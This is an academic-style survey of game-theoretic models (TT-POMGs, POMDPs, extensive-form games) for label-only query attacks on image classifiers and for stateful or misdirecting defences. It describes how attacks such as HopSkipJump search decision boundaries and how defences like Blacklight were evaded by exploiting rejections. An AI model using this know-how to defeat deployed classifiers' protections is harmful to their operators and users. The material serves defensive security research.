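# Turn-taking partially observable Markov games as a model of decision-based attacks and defences

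## Background: query attacks on classifiers and the basic models of decisions and games

A turn-taking partially observable Markov game, or TT-POMG, is a mathematical model of a contest, such as poker, in which players take turns and none of them sees the full state of play. Security researchers have used it to model attacks on machine-learning classifiers. The attacker sends thousands of inputs to a classifier and uses the returned labels to learn how to fool it, while the classifier's operator tries to recognise those queries and corrupt the answers. The attacker cannot look inside the classifier and does not know whether a defence is running, and the operator cannot immediately tell whether a query comes from an attacker or an ordinary customer.

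Amy Greenwald, Jiacui Li and Eric Sodomka introduced the model in 2017, in a chapter on computing best responses and equilibria by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards over many trials. The chapter appeared in *Rohit Parikh on Logic, Language and Society*, edited by Başkent, Moss and Ramanujam. In their preface, the editors describe the chapter as connecting a standard way of presenting games with a process of randomised decisions. This connection is useful for security work because it lets an analyst treat one player's side of a game as a single-player problem.

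Ilias Tsingenopoulos and five co-authors, from KU Leuven and two London universities, applied the model to attacks and defences. They first posted their paper in December 2023 and later retitled it *The Adaptive Arms Race*. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) also wrote a short workshop version, *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*. The full paper came out at RAID, an international symposium on attacks, intrusions and defences. Vera Rimmer announced its acceptance on a personal website in July 2025 (*Recent News*, 2025), and RAID 2025's *Full Program* (2025) lists the talk for 22 October 2025.

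### Attacks that see only labels

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, while a person would notice little or no change. In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026) describe how small changes to a radiograph's pixels could make a diagnostic system miss a malignancy or flag healthy tissue.

The difficulty of finding such an input depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with the model's weights can compute which change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, and typically needs between one and fifty steps. An attacker sees much less of a system behind a web interface. A decision-based attack uses only the labels that the model returns, and can need orders of magnitude more queries than the first attacker needs steps.

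The search starts with an input that already has the label the attacker wants. Suppose the original is a photograph of a cat and the attacker wants the label "dog". The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog and changes it step by step to bring it closer to the cat photograph, querying the model to check that the label stays "dog". The starting photograph is useless as an attack because a person also sees a dog. The attack succeeds when a person sees the cat but the model still labels the picture "dog".

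Write x₀ for the original, d for a measure of distance between images, and ψ(x) = 1 when the model returns the wanted label for x (ψ(x) = 0 otherwise). The attacker's problem is then a constrained minimisation:

minimise d(x, x₀) over x in [0, 1]ⁿ, subject to ψ(x) = 1.

Here n is the number of values in the input (3,072 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image), and d is usually the straight-line distance. The attacker learns about the constraint only through queries, each of which returns a yes or no. This formulation is for a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, ψ(x) = 1 for every wrong label, which makes the task easier. With only two classes, the two versions are the same.

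Evaluators judge an attack over many episodes, each a single run against one original image x₀ with a cap on the number of queries. If b is the best candidate from an episode, the attacker looks for the settings that minimise the expected total of the distance d(b, x₀) over all episodes. The attack success rate is a coarser measure. It is the share of episodes that end with a misclassified input within a set distance of the original, and it depends heavily on the distance chosen.

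HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, is one of two attacks that recur in the experiments. It works at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the model's label changes. The attack repeats three stages: it finds a point on the boundary by binary search, uses a batch of queries around that point to estimate the direction in which the model turns most quickly towards the wanted label, and takes a step in that direction. Most of the queries are measurements rather than serious candidates for the final image. If the answers are truthful, the method provably converges to a stationary point, roughly a place where no small shift brings a further gain.

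Guessing Smart (BAGS), by Brunner and colleagues (2019), proposes a random change to its best candidate so far and keeps the change if the label stays the same and the distance shrinks. It does not estimate a direction, but it biases the random draws towards the sorts of change that experience suggests will work on image models. Every query is therefore a possible new best candidate. This difference from HopSkipJump matters to a defender because HopSkipJump's batches consist of inputs that lie very close together, which are easier to detect than its long jumps.

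### Hardening the model and controlling the answers

Adversarial training is the best-established protection. During training, the developers search for the small perturbation of each example that most increases the model's error, then adjust the weights so that the model classifies the perturbed example correctly. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call this the most reliable mitigation to date but still consider it insufficient against decision-based attacks. One reason is that these attacks need so many queries that they are hard to run inside a training loop. Another is that operators normally freeze a model after validating it, so an attacker can probe the same fixed target for as long as the budget lasts. The workshop paper reports near-perfect success for HopSkipJump against adversarially trained models. The team's fuller experiments support this for small colour photographs, but adversarial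 training made a substantial difference on handwritten digits.

An active defence controls what the system returns without changing the frozen model. It can refuse to answer, or it can misdirect, which means returning a label other than the model's prediction to a query that looks like part of an attack. Such queries are hard to identify because the same photograph of a dog could come from a customer or be an attacker's starting point, and the defence can't tell which from the picture alone. A stateful defence therefore remembers earlier queries and uses them, along with the current one, to choose its answer.

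Tsingenopoulos and colleagues claim that a full defence must be able to give an answer other than the most probable class, and must have a memory on which to base that answer. Truthful answers let each stage of HopSkipJump work as designed, so a defence against it must sometimes answer falsely. Without a memory, the defence would give ordinary customers the same false answers as the attacker. The formal proof covers HopSkipJump, and the paper extends the claim to other decision-based attacks because they resemble it.

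Blacklight, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, is the standard example of a stateful defence. It rounds off the values in each incoming image, hashes the result into short fingerprints, and compares these with the fingerprints of earlier queries. Images that differ by only a slight perturbation share many fingerprints, so Blacklight can detect a run of near-duplicates and reject them. In 2023 Feng and colleagues got past it by modifying existing attacks to exploit the rejections. An attacker learns from each rejection that the query was too similar to an earlier one. Misdirection withholds that signal, although Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that an attacker might still infer when the defence has intervened.

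Feng's team studied a defence and built an attack to beat it, which the security literature calls an "adaptive attack". A more exact word is *adapted*, meaning that somebody configured the attack or defence by hand against a known opponent. An *adaptive* attack or defence tunes itself by interacting with the opponent. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain the difference in terms of knobs. Somebody first has to invent a new knob, such as a transformation of the input that affects the defence but not the model's output, and so far only humans have done this. Then a person or a program has to find the right setting for that knob together with all the older ones. Evaluators have often neglected this second step and run attacks with poor default settings, so the attacks fail and the defence looks stronger than it is. For defences, the same distinction applies between a detection threshold that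 an engineer fixed in advance and one that a program learned by facing attacks.

The record of hand-built attacks and defences is not encouraging. Battista Biggio, who has worked on the security of machine learning for some two decades, gave the opening keynote at RAID 2025, the symposium where the full paper appeared. According to the keynote's abstract, "no bulletproof defense has emerged", and one obstacle is the lack of a systematic, scalable framework for evaluating models under attack. Game models are one candidate for such a framework, and they build on a simpler model with a single decision-maker.

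### Decisions by one player

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a series of decisions whose outcomes can be partly random. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

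Take a machine that is either sound or worn. Each morning its operator runs it or repairs it. A sound machine earns 10 a day and has a 20% chance of being worn by the next morning; a worn one earns 4 and stays worn; a repair costs 5 and gives a sound machine the next day. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

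V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. With γ = 0.9 the solution is about 77 for a sound machine and 64 for a worn one, and the best policy repairs a worn machine at once. Putting the repair off by a day brings the value down from 64 to 62.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker no longer sees the state. Suppose the operator cannot inspect the machine and only sees whether the day's test item is defective, which happens 10% of the time with a sound machine and 50% of the time with a worn one. If the operator thought the machine was 20% likely to be worn, one defective item should raise that estimate to 56%. Good policies now depend on this probability, or equivalently on the whole history of actions and observations. The attacker of a defended classifier is in a similar position,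 because the attacker sees the returned labels but can only infer whether the defence has begun to misdirect.

### Games

The basic model for more than one player is the game tree, and a game in this form is called an extensive-form game. In *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Farina (2024) assigns every node except the end points to one player, who chooses one of the branches leading out of it. The end points specify the payoffs.

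*Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer, 2022) uses the Cuban missile crisis as a small example. The United States moves first and can respond to the Soviet missiles or do nothing. Doing nothing ends the game with payoffs of 0 for the United States and 2 for the Soviet Union. If the United States responds, the Soviet Union chooses between compromise, with payoffs of 2 and 1, and nuclear war, with a payoff of −1,000 for each side.

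A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against given, fixed policies of the other players. In Kroer's game, the United States does best to respond if the Soviet plan is to compromise, which earns it 2 instead of 0, and to do nothing if the Soviet plan is war. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the first, the United States responds and the Soviet Union compromises. In the second, the United States does nothing and the Soviet Union plans war, a threat it would not want to carry out once the United States had responded. Backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back up the tree, leaves only the first equilibrium.

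In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Matching pennies is zero-sum, unlike the crisis, where war ruins both sides. Two players each show a coin, and one wins a penny from the other if the faces match and pays the other a penny if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose every round to an opponent who notices. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances, and a player who does so breaks even on average whatever the other does. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues treat the contest between attacker and defence as zero-sum. This fits the exchange between the two, but it fits less well once the defence is also penalised for wrong answers to ordinary users, because the attacker gains nothing from those.

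Games with hidden information need two further ideas. The first is the information set, which Kroer illustrates with a tiny version of poker. Chance, which appears in the tree as a player with fixed probabilities, deals the first player an ace or a king. The first player looks at the card and raises or folds. After a raise, the second player must act without having seen the card. The tree has one node for "raised with an ace" and another for "raised with a king", and the second player cannot tell which of them the game has reached. These two nodes form an information set, and the second player must use the same strategy at both.

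The second idea is perfect recall, which means that no player ever forgets its own past moves and observations. Formally, all the nodes in any one of a player's information sets must share the same previous information set of that player and the same action taken there. A card player who forgot having raised would violate this condition, as would a defence that stores only the latest hundred queries. Much of the theory of extensive-form games assumes perfect recall, so a modeller has to check that it holds.

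Finding a best response reduces a game to a single-player model. Once the other players' policies are fixed, averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over their moves leaves the remaining player with a Markov decision process (MDP). MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) does this for games in which every player sees the state. *State Uncertainty*, a textbook chapter, adds partial observation to such games the same way one adds it to an MDP, and notes that the result closely resembles the extensive-form games with hidden information that Harold Kuhn described in 1953. Hidden information makes best responses harder to compute. According to *Best Response Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Stochastic Games* (2021), computing one takes only polynomial time when the players have no private information. When they do, the problem is a POMDP and PSPACE-complete, and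 nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems.

Game trees can also be too large to work with. Kroer cites estimates of about 10⁴⁵ nodes for chess and 10¹⁷² for go. The tree for an attack that may send 5,000 queries, each with 3,072 adjustable values, is far too large to write out, so the work on attacks and defences relies on programs that learn from repeated play.

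## What a turn-taking partially observable Markov game is and how it generalises extensive-form games

A game tree has a separate node for every course of play, whereas a TT-POMG can use one state for all courses of play that lead to the same situation, with the same possibilities from there on. Morrill, Greenwald and Bowling (2021) explain in *The Partially Observable History Process* that the TT-POMG was meant to turn extensive-form games into Markov models.

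Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of thirty, and whoever takes the last match wins. The rest of the game depends only on how many matches remain and whose turn it is, so a Markov game needs at most 62 states. The extensive-form tree needs a separate end point for each of the 1,346,269 sequences of ones and twos that add up to thirty. Both players see everything in this game. Hidden information complicates matters, because two paths can lead to the same situation but leave a player knowing different things.

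### The session game

The session game is a toy version of a query attack. Chance first makes the sender an attacker or a benign user, with probability 0.5 each. The sender then submits ten queries. Before each query, an attacker chooses whether to make it "close" or "spread". A close query looks similar to earlier ones with probability 0.8, and a spread query does so with probability 0.1. A benign user has no such choice, and each of their queries looks similar with probability 0.1. For simplicity, the same probabilities apply to the first query. After each query, the defender sees whether it looks similar, then either answers truthfully or misdirects. The session ends after the tenth answer, with payoffs that depend on whether the sender was an attacker and how many answers were truthful.

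The defender never learns during the session who the sender is. The attacker cannot tell whether the label it receives is truthful or whether its query looked similar. An attacker who sends only spread queries produces the same pattern of signals as a benign user, so the defender learns nothing from watching. Close queries are riskier but can be worth more. HopSkipJump, for example, relies on tight batches of queries to find its direction. A modeller can account for this by giving the attacker a larger reward for a truthful answer to a close query.

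### The parts of the definition

A standard definition has nine parts and is close to the serial game in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019). The 2017 chapter by Greenwald, Li and Sodomka may set out some of the parts differently.

- The players are a finite set N = {1, …, n}, together with chance. The session game has two players, the attacker and the defender.
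- The states form a set S. Each state is a full description of the situation, including whatever the players cannot see. In the session game it consists of the sender's type, the number q of queries answered so far, the number k of truthful answers among them, and how far the current round has got.
- The turn function p(s) gives the one player who moves in state s, or gives chance. States where play stops have no mover.
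- A(s) is the set of actions open to the mover in state s, such as "close" and "spread".
- The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) work as in an MDP. After "close", the next state is one with a similar-looking query with probability 0.8.
- The observation function Oᵢ(s, a, s′) gives what player i perceives when the game passes from s to s′. It can be blank. Each player has its own function, so one event can look different to different players.
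- The reward Rᵢ(s, a) is what player i gains or loses at that step. In a zero-sum game with two players, R₁ = −R₂.
- The initial distribution μ gives the probability of each starting state.
- A horizon H ends the game after a set number of steps. A game without a horizon has a discount factor γ below 1, so that the total reward stays finite.

Play starts with a draw of the first state from μ. The player whose turn it is picks an action, the game moves to a new state according to P, every player receives an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. A policy πᵢ for player i takes the whole sequence of that player's past observations and actions and returns a probability for each available action. If every player follows a policy, player i can expect

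Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t of the game, and γ can equal 1 if there is a horizon.

It is easy to define a state that is not Markov. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) points out that the position on a chessboard is not strictly Markov, because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. The state also has to include how often each position has occurred. Similarly, if the defender in a session game blocked a sender after three similar queries, the state would need to include a count of similar queries.

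Two smaller conventions matter in practice. First, the player to move must be able to work out which actions are available from its own observations, so two states that a player cannot tell apart must offer that player the same actions. Otherwise the available actions would reveal information about the hidden state. Second, a player need not see rewards when they arise. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a wallet without looking inside. Similarly, a defender who misdirects a paying customer incurs a real loss but may not learn of it until the customer complains, if the customer ever does.

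Some simpler models are special cases of the TT-POMG. With only one player, it is a POMDP, and if that player also sees the state, it is an MDP. With several players who all see the state, it is an alternating Markov game.

### From a game tree to a TT-POMG

Any game tree with perfect recall becomes a TT-POMG if its nodes are taken as the states. Each node corresponds to the history of moves that leads to it, so the Markov condition holds trivially. The player who owns a node moves there, and the branches from the node are the actions. An action at a player's node leads with certainty to the next node, and a chance node leads to its successors with the probabilities in the tree. When the game reaches a node where player i moves, player i observes only the name of the information set containing that node. Rewards are zero until a terminal node, where each player receives the payoff that the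 tree specifies.

In Kroer's miniature poker game, the first player holds an ace or a king and raises or folds. If the second player can call or fold after a raise, the game becomes a TT-POMG with 11 states: one for the deal, two for the cards, four for the first player's choices and four for the second player's replies. The first player observes "ace" or "king". The second player observes "raised" in both states that follow a raise, and this shared observation replaces the information set of the extensive-form game.

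Perfect recall is needed because a policy in a TT-POMG can use everything its player has seen and done. In a tree with perfect recall, the information set determines this history, so the player has the same policies in both models. If the tree instead described a player who forgets, the translation would let the player use what it had forgotten, which would change the game unless the modeller also restricted the player's policies.

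Timing can also leak information. In Kovařík et al.'s formalism, every player receives an observation after every transition, even if it is blank, so each player can count how many moves have taken place. In the session game, this count could reveal whether the sender is an attacker. Before the defender's first answer, an attacker's session has two steps, the choice of "close" or "spread" and then the draw of the signal, while a benign session has only the draw. Adding a dummy step with a single possible outcome to the benign session prevents the leak by giving both kinds of session the same number of steps.

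This remedy works for any tree that is "timeable", meaning that each node can be assigned a time so that times always increase as play proceeds and all nodes in an information set have the same time. Kovařík and colleagues show that adding dummy chance nodes can then synchronise the whole tree, and that the tree's size grows at most quadratically. A tree is not timeable if, for example, chance decides which of two players moves first and neither can tell whether they are moving first or second. The first player's information set would then need a time both earlier and later than the second player's. A clock would let the players work out the order, and Kovařík and colleagues argue that nobody could play such a game against people in the real world. Contests over a query interface should be timeable, since both sides can have clocks.

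Even in a timeable game, players may not know whose turn it has been. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) calls a game "public-turn-taking" if every player, when it has to decide, knows the full order in which players have moved. The session game is not public-turn-taking, because the defender cannot tell whether an attacker has had a turn. The paper proves that every timeable game with perfect recall has a strategically equivalent public-turn-taking version, whose size is at most proportional to the number of players times the square of the number of nodes in the original game. To make the session game public-turn-taking, it is enough to replace the dummy step in a benign session with an attacker turn that has only one option.

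### From a TT-POMG to a game tree

A TT-POMG with finitely many states and actions and a fixed horizon can also be translated into an extensive-form game by unrolling its states into histories. The root of the tree is a chance node that draws the starting state from μ. Each state is followed by a branch for every action of the mover, and each action by a chance node that draws the next state. The tree contains a separate copy of a state for each path that reaches it. The payoff at an end point is the sum of the rewards along the path to it, discounted if the game has a discount factor. Two nodes belong to the same information set of player i if player i has made the same observations and taken the same actions on the way to both.

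The resulting tree has perfect recall because the information sets contain each player's whole record. Kovařík and colleagues prove the general result for their own class of games, which allows both simultaneous and alternating moves. Unrolling these games produces exactly the timeable trees with perfect recall. Their results assume that play always ends.

Some papers define extensive-form games as a special case of partially observable Markov games. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) requires two extra properties, perfect recall and a tree structure, which means that only one history leads to each state. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) uses the same kind of definition and notes that it covers timeable classical trees, though the paper's results also hold for non-timeable ones.

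A real defence may remember less than the unrolled tree allows, as when a filter stores only the latest hundred queries. Kovařík's team suggests treating such forgetting as a property of the agent rather than of the game. An evaluator who solves the full tree therefore learns what a defender with unlimited memory could achieve, but a deployed filter with a short memory may do worse.

A game without a horizon unrolls into an infinite tree. Morrill and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as the probability that play continues after each round. With γ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, but it can run past any fixed number of rounds. A finite tree can still approximate the game. If the reward in any round is at most 1, the expected total is at most 10, and the rounds after the 44th add less than 0.1 to it. The modeller can cut the tree off there, although a tree that deep is usually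 far too large to build.

### What the extra generality amounts to

The two translations show that, for finite games, a TT-POMG and a game tree give the players the same choices with the same information, and so have the same equilibria. The TT-POMG is a more general way of writing games down, because several paths can lead to one state, players can receive rewards during play, and play can go on forever.

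The session game shows how much the first of these is worth. Each round of an attacker's session can go eight ways, from two choices by the attacker, two signals and two answers. A benign session has four possibilities per round. After ten queries the tree has

8¹⁰ + 4¹⁰ = 1,074,790,400

end points, about 1.07 billion. For the TT-POMG, count the states at turn boundaries, when one query has received its answer and the next has yet to come. After q queries, the number of truthful answers can be anything from 0 to q, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 11 = 66 combinations for each type of sender and 132 states in all. With the opening draw and the positions inside each round, dummy steps included, the total is still only 518. About 264 million of the tree's end points collapse into a single state, the one in which an attacker has received exactly five truthful answers.

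The gap widens quickly as the session gets longer. An eleventh query adds 24 states at turn boundaries but multiplies the attacker's part of the tree by eight. At 5,000 queries, the TT-POMG would have about 25 million such states, which a computer can store, but the tree would have about 10⁴⁵¹⁵ end points.

Rewards during play can make the description shorter still. If the payoff is a sum over the ten answers, the game can give each amount as a reward as it arises. There would be a fixed amount for each truthful answer to an attacker and a fixed amount for each false answer to a benign user. The state then no longer has to include the count of truthful answers, and 22 states at turn boundaries are enough. The count has to stay if the payoff depends on the total in some other way, for instance if the attack succeeds only after six truthful answers.

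None of this shortens the players' policies. The defender does not see the state, so its answer cannot depend on the state directly. It can depend only on the signals the defender has received and the answers it has given. When the qth query arrives, there are 2^(2q−1) possible records of this kind, and over ten queries they add up to 699,050. A complete policy for the defender needs an entry for each of them, in the TT-POMG as much as in the tree. The attacker, who observes less, needs 1,023. The saving from 1.07 billion to 132 is therefore a saving in description. (If the attacker's policy is fixed and known, the defender can condense its record into a belief state, but that takes a further argument.)

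Before they wrote the chapter, Greenwald, Li and Sodomka had encountered long histories in a 2012 paper, *Approximating Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information and Multi-Unit Demand*. They studied auctions that sell one good per round by sealed bid. They fixed the strategies of all bidders but one and modelled the remaining bidder's problem as an MDP. Each state is a history of everything that bidder has bid and heard from the auctioneer. The only reward comes after the last round and equals the value of the goods won minus their cost.

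The number of histories grows quickly, so the team merged those whose differences didn't matter. If all rivals are alike in advance, it does not matter which of them wins a round for the first time. A bidder who loses also learns the same thing whether the losing bid was low or a little higher. With these mergers, the number of states stops growing with the number of bidders once there are at least as many bidders as rounds, and the team could solve the MDP exactly. The method merges what one bidder knows, whereas a TT-POMG merges states of the whole game without changing what each player knows.

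*Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) explains why researchers use game trees even though they can be exponentially larger than the equivalent game on states. For a zero-sum game with perfect recall, an algorithm can find the equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree, whereas the general problem on states is provably hard. Even so, a leading linear-programming method took over four days and 25 gigabytes of memory on a simplified version of Texas Hold'em. McMahan's algorithm reached a comparable approximation in a little over two hours with less than 1.5 gigabytes.

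McMahan's thesis also proposes a compromise that relaxes the requirement that the tree keep every past action apart. Suppose a robot plans a route of a hundred steps while an opponent decides where to put its cameras. An ordinary tree branches at each of the robot's steps, even if the opponent sees none of them. In McMahan's "convex extensive-form games", the whole route can be a single choice at one node, drawn from a continuous set that represents all possible randomised routes. Instead of perfect recall, players need only "sufficient recall", which means that they remember their observations but can forget some details of their own past actions. The representation can be exponentially smaller than the ordinary tree, and under reasonable conditions zero-sum games can still be solved in polynomial time. A TT-POMG can merge any histories with the same future, including those that differ in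 the opponent's hidden moves, but it doesn't guarantee a polynomial-time solution.

The thesis also shows that trees can repeat if every stretch of hidden information has a bounded length and ends in a situation that all players can see. Each stretch can then be its own tree, and the game moves from one to the next. In a poker tournament, for example, the cards are hidden within a hand, but everyone can count the chips afterwards. McMahan warns that the approach does not produce tractable games when an adversary may go unobserved for long periods. A defender facing a query attack is usually in that situation. The approach could still help if something regularly revealed who the sender was, such as an identity check at the end of each session.

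### Choosing between the TT-POMG and its rivals

The game tree is the natural choice for a game small enough to write out in full, because the solution methods with the strongest guarantees take the tree as input. For larger games, the modeller can choose between several models defined on states or histories, which differ in what the modeller has to specify.

The most common alternative to the TT-POMG is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), which many papers call a partially observable Markov game. All players act at every step, and their joint action determines the rewards and the next state. Morrill and colleagues describe how to convert a POSG into a TT-POMG by having the players choose one after another and hiding each choice until everyone has chosen. In matching pennies, the first player would put down a coin and cover it with a hand before the second player chooses. Converting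 a TT-POMG into a POSG means giving every waiting player a single action, "do nothing". Since each model can represent the other, the choice between them is one of convenience. The POSG is better when players act at the same time, like robots moving around the same room, because turn-taking would add steps, as well as states for the hidden choices. It is awkward for games in which one player waits for another. *PettingZoo* (2020), which describes a software interface for training several learning agents together, calls simultaneous stepping a poor conceptual fit for strictly turn-based games like poker. A sender who waits for each label before choosing the next query is also playing a turn-based game.

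Kovařík and colleagues propose a third model, the factored-observation stochastic game. It allows any subset of the players to act in a given state, and it splits each observation into a public part, such as a card placed face up on the table, and a private part, such as a card in a player's hand. Information is public if everyone receives it and it is obvious to everyone that they all have. The distinction matters to algorithms that break a large game into smaller pieces, the approach behind the strongest poker programs of the late 2010s. Every player can ignore situations that don't fit the face-up cards, and can count on the others to do the same.

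A classical game tree cannot supply this information, because it does not specify what a player knows when it is someone else's turn. Kovařík's team shows that the information cannot always be recovered from the tree, by constructing two games with different public information but the same classical tree. Reconstruction also fails in familiar games. For one course of play in limit Texas Hold'em, the best earlier method finds five public stages where intuition suggests twelve. A modeller who plans to use such decomposition should therefore mark public observations from the start. This takes little extra work, since a TT-POMG with public observations marked is essentially the serial form of the model Kovařík's team uses. In a query attack, for example, the returned label is public between the sender and the defender, but only the defender knows whether it is truthful.

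The partially observable history process of Morrill and colleagues instead has a single agent and groups everything else, including opponents, teammates and chance, into a second figure called the daimon. The agent and the daimon take turns, and the environment's only state is the permanent record of their actions. The modeller specifies who moves first, which actions are legal, what the agent observes and how likely play is to continue. The starting point can also be random. The agent keeps its own summary of what it has seen, in whatever form its designer chooses.

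Morrill and colleagues say that POSGs, TT-POMGs and factored-observation games all bring "unnecessary complications" to reinforcement learning centred on a single agent. They recommend their own model when an MDP would leave out hidden information or other players, or when the structure of a fuller model is a burden, but they do not want to replace those fuller models. Theirs would suit an engineer who wants a filter to improve from its own logs without assumptions about who sends the queries. The daimon has no stated goals, so the process alone does not define an equilibrium to compute. Instead, the agent's behaviour is judged by whether some other behaviour would have served it better over the rounds it has already played.

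An evaluator who wants to know how well the best possible attacker could do needs more than that, because a best response is defined only for a player with its own actions, observations and rewards. The modeller can add these to the history process by writing one process for each player and another for chance, all sharing the same record. But this removes most of the simplicity, and the record still grows with every query, whereas a TT-POMG could merge histories into states. The TT-POMG's extra parts are therefore worth specifying for a contest with two explicit sides, long sessions and alternating moves.

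## Deciding whether an attack by repeated queries needs a game model

A TT-POMG is worth the effort when the players take turns, each side lacks information that the other has, the effects of single moves add up over many rounds, and each side would change its behaviour if the other did. If any of these features is missing, the evaluator can usually answer their question with a simpler model.

### The four features

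Turns alternate at a query interface because the sender submits an input and waits for the label. HopSkipJump complicates this slightly by sending its measurement queries in batches, in which no query depends on the answers to the others. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) sets the first batch at 100 queries and increases later ones with the square root of the iteration number, so the 25th has 500. The model can still alternate turns by giving the attacker only one available action until the batch is finished. If several attackers sent queries at the same moment, a POSG, in which everyone acts at once, would fit better. *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023; later retitled) avoids this case by assuming only one attack at a time.

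How much is hidden from each side depends on the interface. An operator who could tie every query to a known customer would have little doubt about who is attacking. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues assume that operators cannot do this, because attackers can open several accounts, use VPNs or work together, so their defence judges queries by content alone. The attacker's uncertainty depends on the form of the defence, because an attacker can see that a query was refused but not that a label is false. If nothing were hidden from either side, an alternating Markov game would be enough.

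One label gives the attacker very little information, so a decision-based attack becomes dangerous only over many queries. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Guessing Smart*, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their attack, BAGS, succeeded on 4% of the photographs after 500 queries and on 85% after 15,000. They also tried a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares examples on another model, with full access to its weights, and tries them on the target. That attack succeeded on 7% after 500 queries and on 9% after 15,000. A transfer attack that works usually does so early, when a stateful defence has few past queries to draw on.

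The fourth feature, an opponent who reacts, separates a game from a single-player problem. A contest with only the other three features can be modelled with one decision-maker.

### When a simpler model is enough

If the attacker can see the model's weights, the contest is a one-shot min-max problem, and adversarial training tries to solve it:

minimise over φ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h_φ(x + δ), y) ].

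Here h_φ is the classifier with weights φ, x is a training example with the correct label y, δ is a perturbation no larger than ε, and L measures the classifier's error. The developer chooses the weights, and the attacker sees them and replies with the worst perturbation for each example. The attacker may need 40 steps of computation to find it, but the developer makes no decision between those steps, so they amount to a single move. A sequential game is also unnecessary for attackers who send no queries. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite a zero-sum game by Bose and colleagues in which the attacker prepares examples against a whole family of models without querying the target, so there is no exchange of queries and answers to model.

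A decision process, rather than a game, is enough when one side never changes. Against a frozen model that always answers truthfully, the attack is an MDP. The attacker does not know where the decision boundary lies, but can treat this as unknown transition probabilities and learn them over many sessions. If a fixed defence with a hidden memory protects the model, the attacker's problem becomes a POMDP.

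The same holds for a defender who faces a fixed attacker. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) covers a simulated exercise in network defence. At each step the defender acts, then the attacker. The state records how far the attacker has got with each computer, from not knowing that it exists to having full control or interrupting its services. The defender sees only what an intrusion detection system reports. The exercise has turns, hidden information and lasting consequences, but the model has only one player because the attacker's moves are part of the transition probabilities. The solution is a strategy against that attacker, with no guarantee that it will work against one who changes tactics in response.

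A POMDP is sufficient for finding out how far the best attacker could get against a deployed filter that will not change. A company choosing which filter to deploy, knowing that attackers will study it afterwards, needs a game model, in which both the attack and the filter can vary.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that decision-based attacks push both sides into that second situation. Truthful answers let the attack succeed, so the operator needs an active defence. An active defence hurts attackers who do not adapt, so they adapt, and then the defence must too. They support this argument with three propositions and a corollary, each of which has gaps.

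### Proposition III.1: false answers and a memory

Let bᵢ be the best candidate from episode i and x₀ᵢ the original image. According to Proposition III.1, an adversarially trained model can achieve

E[ Σ d(bᵢ, x₀ᵢ) ] ≥ ε

against HopSkipJump only if its answers sometimes differ from the most probable class and depend on context such as past queries. The threshold ε is the distance below which an attack counts as a success.

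The proof of the first requirement is by contradiction. If the model always returned its most probable class, HopSkipJump would work as designed and converge to a stationary point. The proof treats convergence as ending within the threshold, which contradicts the inequality. Since the weights are frozen, only the rule that turns the model's scores into an answer can change.

An attack can converge to a stationary point and still end outside the threshold. In the convergence theorem of Chen and colleagues, a stationary point is one where the straight line from the original image meets the decision boundary at a right angle. The theorem bounds how quickly the angle approaches 90 degrees, but not the final distance from the original. If the boundary is a flat surface 5 units from the original, an attack that converges perfectly still ends 5 units away. Adversarial training is meant to move the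 boundary outwards in this way, so the proof assumes that hardening has failed.

The results of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues include a counterexample. They ran HopSkipJump against an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with no active defence. The classifier returned its true predictions and kept no record of earlier queries, yet the mean distance after 5,000 queries was 3.41, above their threshold of 3. Some individual episodes may still have succeeded, and a larger budget would probably have reduced the mean. Still, for an operator who can expect attacks of a few thousand queries, a result at that budget is more useful than one about the limit as the number of queries grows.

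The inequality also needs correcting, because it bounds a sum over episodes and the proposition only makes sense for the mean. With 100 episodes and a threshold of 3, an attack that ended an average of 0.03 from the original would count as stopped.

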